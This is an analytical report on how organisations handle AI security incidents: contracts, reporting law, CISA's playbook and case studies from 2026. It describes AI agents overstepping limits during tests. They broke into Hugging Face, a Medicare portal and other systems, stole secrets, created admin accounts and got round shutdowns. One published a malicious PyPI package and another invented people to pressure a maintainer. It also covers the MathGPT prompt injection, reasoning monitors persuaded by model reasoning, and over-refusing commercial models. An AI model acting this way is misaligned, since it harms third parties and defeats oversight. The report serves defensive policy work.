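The Australian centre and its partners want organisations to decide in writing who owns the risk of an agent and who is responsible for its errors, which takes little effort. In their example, a group of agents wrongly approves a payment. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice was at fault. A named owner has a reason to ask for better logs before an incident, since the owner won't be able to repair them during one. The agencies advise developers to build in a single audit log of all exchanges between agents, and the owner can make that a condition of purchase.

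The retailer and the vendor should each name a person and a deputy who can act at night and at weekends. A shared mailbox isn't enough, because a message can go unread until Monday.

The Code requires organisations to tailor AI security training to people's roles. The retailer might teach customer-service staff to save a strange answer before they try to reproduce it, and teach security analysts to retrieve the documents the chatbot used to produce it. The vendor's support staff also need training, or they may classify a report of a fraudulent link as a complaint about answer quality. Sotiropoulos recommends having language-model specialists available to investigate complaints about a chatbot. A small shop won't employ such specialists, so it has to get their help through its contract.

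#### Contract terms

Sotiropoulos describes a chatbot's developers leaving a model provider because it refuses to put certain protections in the contract. They choose a rival whose terms cover data encryption, isolation and retention, limit the logging of customer data, and ban using that data to retrain the model. The example shows that a buyer can sometimes get better terms by switching providers, though a single shop has little influence over a large model company.

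Those terms protect privacy, but the limit on logging also leaves the provider with less evidence after an incident. The operator then has to keep the evidence itself. A contract between the retailer and its vendor could deal with this and other gaps through terms such as these, in which the periods are only illustrative:

- The vendor preserves the records of a disputed conversation as soon as the retailer asks, and delivers them within four hours at no extra charge. They include the retrieved documents, tool calls, model version and recent changes to settings.
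- Whichever party holds those records keeps them for 90 days. A customer may not notice a fraudulent payment until it appears on a bank statement 45 days later, when a 30-day log would already be gone.
- The vendor gives a month's notice of planned model changes and immediate notice of urgent ones. It keeps the old version available for 60 days, so that staff can replay an incident or roll back.
- The vendor tells the retailer when other clients report the same fault, without naming them.
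- The contract states which party may stop the assistant, and whether the vendor may do so without asking.
- The vendor obtains matching terms from the company that runs the model.

The other terms may be worthless without the last one, because a vendor can't keep an old model available for 60 days if the company that runs the model withdraws it after 14.

#### Exercises

Governments have rehearsed this kind of cooperation with AI companies. On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through an imaginary incident and deciding what they would do at each stage. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that officials from other countries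 also took part. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but an official told Axios that it explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them.

CISA held a second exercise in September 2024, where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations tested a draft of the JCDC playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to use the two exercises to see how companies would respond to an AI incident with several stages, find weaknesses in their plans and the government's, and learn what information each side needed from the other. The lessons went into the final playbook.

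Both exercises predate most of the advice on agents, and they dealt mainly with cooperation between companies and government. An operator and its vendor need to test something more basic, which is whether the vendor can supply records on time. The retailer could create a test conversation, phone the vendor's emergency contact on a Saturday evening and ask for the full record. If the contract promises it within four hours and it arrives on Wednesday, the retailer has found the problem before a real incident. The two firms could also adapt the first exercise's scenario, which CISA has since put online.

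### Should developers carry more of the work?

The 2023 *Guidelines* contain the main argument for giving developers more duties. The NCSC and its partners reason that users usually can't see enough of an AI component, or lack the expertise, to understand and address its risks. The provider should therefore take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. Where the provider can't remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

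This also takes less work overall. Suppose 400 retailers use the same assistant, and each would need two days to build a tool that exports conversation records. That comes to 800 days of work, and some retailers would never build one. The vendor might spend 20 days building one tool for all of them.

The case against holding developers responsible is that they can't know or control how every operator uses their models. An operator decides whether its agent may pay refunds, read outside reports or start a warehouse line. In the agencies' procurement agent example, the organisation itself granted the excessive access that let an attacker approve payments. A developer could prevent such mistakes only by forbidding powerful uses or monitoring its customers closely, and few retailers would want a model company to read every conversation. Operators might also take less care over permissions if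 they thought somebody else was responsible for the result.

Extra duties would also burden small developers more than large ones. A large model company can staff an emergency line. A small group that has published its model's weights can't withdraw copies from other people's machines, and may stop publishing if the law or its customers expect it to support everyone who downloads the weights.

These arguments conflict less if providing the tools for incident response is treated separately from deciding how the system is used. Developers and vendors should supply usable logs, stable versions and a reliable way to stop the system, because operators often can't build these themselves. Operators should decide what the system may do and when to stop it, because they know how serious a mistake would be.

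The UK Code needs a stronger duty on records in particular. Under the Code, developers "may" share their log of changes to prompts and settings, and "may" could become "shall" when an operator is investigating an incident. Developers could reasonably object that the full log might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, so they could meet the duty by providing a dated summary of what changed or by showing the details to an independent investigator. Even with only the summary, the retailer could decide whether to check the vendor's latest update or its own help pages first.

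## Who has to be told, and how quickly?

Even a vendor with perfect records can't help until somebody contacts it. Suppose that at 16:40 on a Friday, an employee of the retailer, a British firm, reads a chat in which the assistant gave one customer the names, addresses and recent orders of several others. She doesn't yet know that the customer had pasted in a prompt injection, or that the same trick has worked in 60 other chats and exposed the data of 1,200 people.

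She has to tell the security team and the assistant's owner. The vendor, the customers, the national cyber agency and the regulators must then be told. The agencies' AI guidance covers some of these notifications but mostly leaves the timing to the organisation.

### From the first employee to the regulator

Outcome RS.CO-02 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation notifies internal and external stakeholders of incidents, but it doesn't specify who they are or set a time limit. The retailer has to give employees a specific way to report an incident, such as a phone number that somebody always answers. If an employee files an ordinary ticket on Friday afternoon and nobody opens it until nine on Monday, more than 64 hours will have passed.

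That matters because UK data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a leak of personal data after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, counts an organisation as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board's guidelines no longer bind British firms, but UK law has much the same wording. An employee who sees strangers' addresses in a transcript is close to certain of a leak, so under the Board's test the retailer has until 16:40 on Monday to report it. Whoever opens the ticket at nine that morning has 7 hours and 40 minutes left.

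The security team confirms the leak and tells the system's owner, the manager responsible for the assistant. Nelson and colleagues recommend that a policy state who may disconnect technology, and the retailer also needs a clear rule about who may notify outsiders. Without one, lawyers, press officers and security staff can spend the weekend arguing about whether the facts are certain enough to share.

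The retailer should phone the vendor within the hour, without waiting to learn whose fault the leak was. No general law requires this. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to tell the provider first about a serious incident, but the EU has postponed those rules. A vendor that handles personal data for the retailer must already report a breach to the retailer without undue delay. For faults that don't involve personal data, the retailer relies on its contract to require the vendor to tell it.

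The retailer also has to tell its customers without undue delay if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. It probably has to here, because a fraudster needs only an address and a recent order to write a convincing fake delivery notice. Customers may not believe the warning, though. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that 46% of 1,000 UK adults surveyed had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. The email company Exclaimer published the survey and has an interest in people worrying about fake messages, but a real breach notice does look like phishing, since both tell people to check their account or change a password. The retailer should leave links out of its warning and post the same text on its website, so customers can compare the two.

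Telling the national cyber agency about an incident is usually voluntary, but some reports to regulators are compulsory. The 2023 *Guidelines* from the NCSC and its partners encourage providers to take part in information-sharing communities and to escalate issues to the wider community when needed, but leave providers to judge which issues to escalate.

These steps can happen in any order. Customers can protect themselves as soon as they hear, but telling a regulator can wait until Saturday with little harm. For the Friday leak, reasonable targets would be to reach the security team within 10 minutes, the owner within 30, the vendor within an hour, and the customers most at risk that same evening.

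### CISA's voluntary route

CISA's JCDC playbook has the most detailed advice on what to tell an agency. CISA wrote it for its JCDC partners, but other organisations can also report through CISA's online portal. CISA says users can save and update reports there, and share them with colleagues or with clients they are reporting for. Updating is useful for AI incidents because the cause may take weeks to find.

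CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. It includes questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). People filing a report describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The retailer could list its prompt injection under hacking techniques, but an agent that misbehaved without an attacker doesn't fit any of the four categories.

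The sender marks the information with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international scheme that limits how far a recipient may pass it on:

- **TLP:RED:** only the individuals who receive it
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** only the recipient's organisation
- **TLP:AMBER:** the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know
- **TLP:GREEN:** the wider security community, but not the public
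- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone

A nervous retailer would do better to split the information than to mark everything red, because CISA could not use a report marked entirely red to warn other shops with the same assistant. The retailer could share the text of the attack under green, with customers' details removed, and keep the number of victims under amber+strict.

The playbook's checklist for sharing information has nine parts, most of which would suit any cyber incident. The items specific to AI include the model's name and version, the adversarial prompt, and the model's response. Another operator can use the prompt to search its own logs for the same attack and try the attack on a test copy of its system. If the test produces a harmless result, the version helps the operator judge how much weight to give it, since a newer model may respond differently.

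The playbook includes a completed example about MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions. The site had the model turn each question into a short Python program, which it then ran on its own server. In January 2023, a user found that he could override the model's instructions and have it write other programs. One displayed the server's environment variables, settings that included the site's secret key for GPT-3. A thief with the key could have used up the site's GPT-3 budget. Another program never finished running, so the site stopped responding. The user told the people responsible, who filtered certain prompts and replaced the key.

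The example shows why a report should include the exact prompt. If other firms heard only that somebody had stolen a key through a chatbot, they might check how they store their keys. From the prompt, they could see that the deeper fault was running code that a stranger could dictate. MathGPT is an easier case than most, however, because the attacker came forward and could explain what he had typed. The retailer may not have the prompt if it followed the UK advice to avoid logging full conversations, and it may not know the model's version if the vendor won't disclose it.

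CISA compares reports to find connections between incidents that look separate, and it can share what it learns as far as the label allows. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, as saying the reports help it identify new campaigns and "warn potential targets". The retailer shouldn't expect CISA to repair its assistant.

CISA intended to update the playbook regularly, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. CISA does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026, so the checklist predates most of the agencies' advice on agents.

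### Legal protection for those who report

The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures in the ways it prescribes. The Act also exempts the shared information from public-records requests. The adversarial prompt is probably an indicator, because it shows how someone bypassed a control. Before sharing it, the company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, so the retailer would need to delete the customers' names from the model's response.

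The Act is in force as of early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and it has since lapsed and been briefly renewed several times (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

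On 1 November, 35 business groups told Congress in a letter that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The groups represent firms that would face lawsuits without the Act, but their argument is sound. If the Act lapses, information that companies shared beforehand stays protected, but a firm that wants to report on 12 December will probably consult its lawyers first. Other operators may suffer the same attack while it does so.

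The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program offers a second protection that does not depend on the Act. It can keep voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure, but it doesn't offer the same immunity from lawsuits. Australia went further in one respect with laws passed in 2024 that restrict how the government may use what a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate about an incident. Regulators can't simply use the report against the company, though they can still obtain the same facts by other means.

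### What the law requires

The table lists the main duties that could apply to an AI incident. Most cover only certain kinds of organisation.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law (UK GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; without undue delay for people at high risk | Information Commissioner; affected people | In force |
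| EU NIS2 directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority; service users where appropriate | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | National response team and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 |
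| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident involving the system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | National market surveillance authority | Not yet: the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
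| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Not in force: the final rule was still at the White House on 10 November |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
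| UK network security regulations of 2018 | An incident with a significant or substantial effect on an essential or digital service | 72 hours | The sector's regulator | In force until the Bill below changes them |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A significant incident, including some that haven't yet disrupted a service | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Regulator and NCSC; some providers must then tell customers | Not yet law: due back in the House of Lords on 7 December |
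| Australia's critical infrastructure law | A cyber incident affecting a critical asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant; otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate | In force |
| Australia's Privacy Act | A data breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Privacy regulator; affected people | In force |

Of the two American laws, CIRCIA applies to operators of critical infrastructure, whatever software they use. Congress passed it in 2022, after attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline exposed the limits of voluntary cooperation, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Until CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it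 defines by the very large amount of computing power used in training. The critical safety incidents it covers include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if no attacker was involved. A voluntary EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable models, including five days for a serious cyber security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

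The UK Bill is still changing. Ministers have widened the test for which incidents count (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October, the government tabled a further amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, so any AI-specific duties may come well after the Bill becomes law. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

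The Bill could leave operators waiting, because digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would not have to tell affected customers until they had sent the full report to the Information Commissioner. Suppose the retailer's vendor falls under the Bill and discovers an incident at noon on Monday. It could send its full report at noon on Thursday and only then start working out which customers to tell. If personal data has leaked, the retailer should hear sooner under data protection law. If the fault has corrupted stock orders instead, the retailer could go on using the faulty system for more than three days.

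An organisation may also have to report the same event several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a US utility can be required to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the final CIRCIA rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The EU has built a shared portal for the Cyber Resilience Act, which should let a manufacturer submit one report instead of several, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026).

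### Two cases

The first case is the Friday leak. In the second, the retailer tells an AI agent to get 300 late parcels delivered by the weekend. The agent finds a flaw in a courier firm's booking system and cancels other shippers' deliveries to make room. One of those shippers is a pharmacy, and 40 patients get their medicine a day late. Nobody attacked the agent or told it to interfere with other firms' bookings.

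The table shows who would probably have to report if the same events happened in each jurisdiction.

| Law | Leak after prompt injection | Agent that cancels deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | The retailer | The courier, if losing the bookings put people at risk |
| NIS2 | The retailer, if it runs an online marketplace or belongs to another listed sector | The courier, if it is large enough and the incident is significant |
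| Cyber Resilience Act | The vendor, if the assistant counts as a digital product | Unclear: an exploited vulnerability counts only if a "malicious actor" used it |
| AI Act | Nobody: a shopping assistant is not normally a high-risk system | Nobody, unless the harm is serious enough to involve the model's developer |
| CIRCIA | Nobody yet | Nobody yet; the courier, if the final rule covers it |
| SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody, since no one died or was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer |
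| UK Bill | Nobody yet; later perhaps the vendor | Nobody yet; later perhaps a firm that manages the courier's systems |
| Australian laws | The retailer, if serious harm is likely | The courier, if it runs critical freight infrastructure |

#### The leak

The retailer doesn't need to know what caused the leak before it reports. Data protection law covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so the disagreements over what counts as an AI incident don't affect whether it has to report. The report must describe the breach, roughly how many people and records it involves, the likely consequences and what the retailer is doing about them. If the retailer doesn't have all the details within 72 hours, it can send them in stages.

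The report does not have to include the adversarial prompt or the model's version, the two facts that other users of the assistant need most. The retailer could therefore tell the Information Commissioner everything the law requires while 399 other shops remain open to the same attack. It could warn them through CISA, the NCSC or the vendor, but none of the rules in the table require it to.

The Cyber Resilience Act might oblige the vendor to report, though it is unclear whether the Act covers prompt injection. An assistant sold as part of a software product is more likely to be covered than a pure online service, which may fall outside the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a model's tendency to obey instructions planted in the text it reads. If regulators read the definition that way, a vendor might have to report a weakness that the NCSC thinks may never go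 away completely. Regulators will also need to decide whether each new wording of an attack counts as a new vulnerability.

#### The agent

In the second case, nearly every possible duty falls on the courier, which knows the least about what happened. Its staff see cancelled bookings and an unfamiliar account, so they will probably report an intruder. The retailer has the agent's log, but none of these laws clearly requires it to tell the courier, the pharmacy or a regulator. The victim can take months to find out. The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June.

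CISA's playbook may not cover an event in which the agent's own system stayed secure. The UK's minister for AI told Parliament in a written statement on 12 October that departments were developing plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The statement doesn't name an office that an operator should call.

The retailer should phone the courier first and send it the times, the account names and a list of the bookings the agent changed. The courier can then restore the bookings and tell the pharmacy which patients to contact. The retailer should also tell the model's developer, which may have other customers whose agents look for the same kind of shortcut. The retailer can then make a voluntary report to the NCSC that day.

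The gap is even larger when a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves. The operator may not have to tell any regulator, because no data has leaked and no service has stopped. Someone who can reach the user most needs to know, but the agencies' AI guidance doesn't identify that person.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Companies have good reasons to stay quiet about failures, so voluntary reporting will tend to miss the most embarrassing ones. In November, a committee of MPs listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. A company also can't judge how important its own report is, because one strange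 shipment may look like a local fault until an agency compares it with similar cases elsewhere.

Mandatory reporting can lead firms to file on time but say almost nothing. SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline* reflects a common worry about short deadlines, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned against deadlines that leave no time for analysis. The worry is stronger for AI incidents because their cause is often still unknown after a day. A firm that fears a fine may have its lawyers write a brief, cautious report, and a small firm may take its only engineer off the repair to fill in the form.

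A first report can be useful even if it doesn't give a cause. Suppose 50 shops report on the same day that their assistant "behaved unexpectedly". The agency can't tell whether they have one problem or 50. If each report also gives the model's version and the time of the first bad answer, which a good log would show, an analyst may see within minutes that all 50 problems began after the same update. The agency could then warn the vendor's other customers that afternoon.

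The 24-hour limits are also less demanding than they sound. According to Business Quarter, the first notice under the UK Bill would contain only basic information about the organisation, the affected service and the incident. An operator with the right phone number and a prepared form could send that in 15 minutes. The notice should also say whether the system is still running, because an agency may need to act quickly if an agent is still active in another organisation's network.

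Mandatory reporting works best for events with a visible and serious effect, such as stolen records, a service outage or damage to another company's systems. It should apply whether or not there was an attacker and cover the agent's operator as well as the victim, which would close the gap in the courier case.

Reporting near misses is harder to make compulsory. An agent's failed attempt to cancel somebody's deliveries may be an important warning, but a law that required a report on every blocked action could send an agency millions of reports. Narayan's statement says the UK government is considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. A voluntary scheme with permanent legal protection would probably collect better accounts than a threat of fines, since a company that admits to a near miss usually gains only other people's warnings in return.

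Regulators should also accept "cause unknown" as a complete answer in the first 72 hours. An operator that feels it has to name a cause will name the most likely one, and other operators may then search their systems for the wrong fault.

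## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the guidance?

During 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) entered other people's computer systems or tried to interfere with them. No outside attacker directed the agents. National cyber security agencies had written most of their advice before the first case became public in July, so the cases are a fair but small test of it. The AI Incident Database also lists an August report of a similar case, in which a Meta model exploited a weakness in a real outside service during a test.

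### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July, an intruder moved through the company's production systems, collecting credentials and copying private code. The intrusion ended after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, but that the company didn't know which model it used. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

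OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own agents. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, without some of the usual safeguards, and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report acknowledge that the company had already had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Responders traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to agents in a test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of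 it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agencies' advice on monitoring would not have helped much here, because the alerts went off but people misjudged what they meant. The leaders who handled the July alert didn't grasp the importance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen six weeks earlier. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The same difficulty makes the official definitions hard to apply.

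The case is also good evidence for stopping everything first, rather than making a narrow stop, when an agent may be working around its controls. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and let the tests resume, and the agents found another route within about a day.

On 19 July, a new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Some of them reused a stolen key that other agents had left in the rebuilt service, and responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Responders therefore have to look for what an agent leaves behind as well as for the agent itself. On 29 July, days after OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family of models, staff found one more version still running. The agencies' advice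 to keep a register of agents is meant for this situation.

OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause if somebody had rated the alert that severe. The rule also depends on a working kill switch, and OpenAI's failed during the September escape, less than four weeks after the company published the rule.

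Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days, which supports letting AI help with diagnosis. But the first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused to process the logs because the recorded commands looked like an attack. Staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

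OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing details. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. An account name and one of OpenAI's server names also appeared in both investigations. If they had shared only vague reports of "unusual agent activity", each company could have ended up studying half of the incident, so the case supports CISA's request for exact technical details.

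### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent took public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

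Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the news took to travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, and the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it divide as follows:

- **Up to 54 days to find it.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs.
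- **At least 29 days to tell the victim.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.
- **Nine days inside government.** The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute all had to wait.

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it about 35 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox, although the agency has a 24-hour security operations centre. They then spent several days confirming that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described.

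The wording of OpenAI's email may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one, although OpenAI also wrote that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. A phone call to say that OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal in June would probably have reached senior people sooner.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

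The 2023 *Guidelines* encourage providers to escalate issues to the wider community "when needed". This case shows how weak that phrase is, because OpenAI decided when escalation was needed and took at least four weeks to do so.

OpenAI was slower still in the case of a German wiki that its agents had been editing since 24 May. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting their pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it, and that the company said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment, in which an AI system departs from what people intended, as a matter for research papers.

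OpenAI is right that no clear standard existed. But a moderator who is deleting an agent's pages by hand should at least get an email from its owner.

### Anthropic's four tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cyber security tests. It stopped all such tests that day, before it knew how serious the problem was. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

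A partner company, Irregular, built the test environments. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. Advice on dividing work between firms usually covers what happens after a failure, but these firms simply needed a named person to check from inside the test environment whether it could reach the internet.

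None of the victims that Anthropic reached by 30 July had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in transcripts that the search had left out, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for a model to read, and found nothing else as serious. A team that declares an incident closed should therefore be able to say which records it hasn't searched.

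Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

Its researchers had replayed the PyPI incident from different points and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

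The PyPI incident supports the agencies' advice to check an agent's account against other records, and extends it to automated reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded them too. The monitors that watch and block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

### AISI's test

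Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Reassessing risk for new models is easy to recommend but can be hard to do in time, even for an institute whose job is to study such risks.

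The harmful activity began on 25 July and set off a network alert on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, AISI staff had ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models, without waiting for a diagnosis. That was much faster than OpenAI's response nine days earlier, though AISI had been warned by the earlier incident and could stop its tests without cutting off any customers.

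The agent's most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Another person suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and gives much of the credit to human judgement.

The agencies also recommend human approval before serious actions, but they mean approval by the operator's own staff. The reviewers in this case were strangers whom the agent was trying to deceive, so the case seems to support the advice only indirectly. The open-source project required a person to approve code before accepting it, whereas PyPI published first and checked afterwards. That difference probably mattered more than anything AISI did before the alert.

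AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report on 4 August. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted.

### The cases compared

| Response step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face first; OpenAI separately | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI, from a network alert |
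| Longest delay before the agent's operator noticed | Up to 54 days | 11 days from the start of the intrusion to the link with OpenAI; earlier signs from late May | About seven months | Three days |
| Who limited the damage | Nobody: the breach was over | Hugging Face, by cutting network access | PyPI in one case; one model stopped by itself in another | AISI, a maintainer and a member of the public |
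| First explanation | A vulnerability in the portal | An AI agent of unknown origin | Models that thought they were in a simulation | Persistence on a hard, sometimes faulty task |
| When the victims heard | 83 days after the breach | They found it themselves; OpenAI told them of its role on 20 July | 27 July for the first three incidents | Before 4 August in GitHub's case |
| When the public heard | By 24 September | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July; September for the fourth incident | 4 August |

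Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have kept running the faulty tests, and the victims would probably still not know about the incidents. This strongly supports sharing information early, as CISA asks in its playbook, although the warning came from a public blog post rather than an official channel.

The agents in these incidents were also stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the Hugging Face incident. At AISI, faulty instructions made some agents think that their task had no permitted solution. Two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their intended targets, and the Medicare agent had just failed to get its data elsewhere. AISI adds that some agents misbehaved even when they had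 what they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

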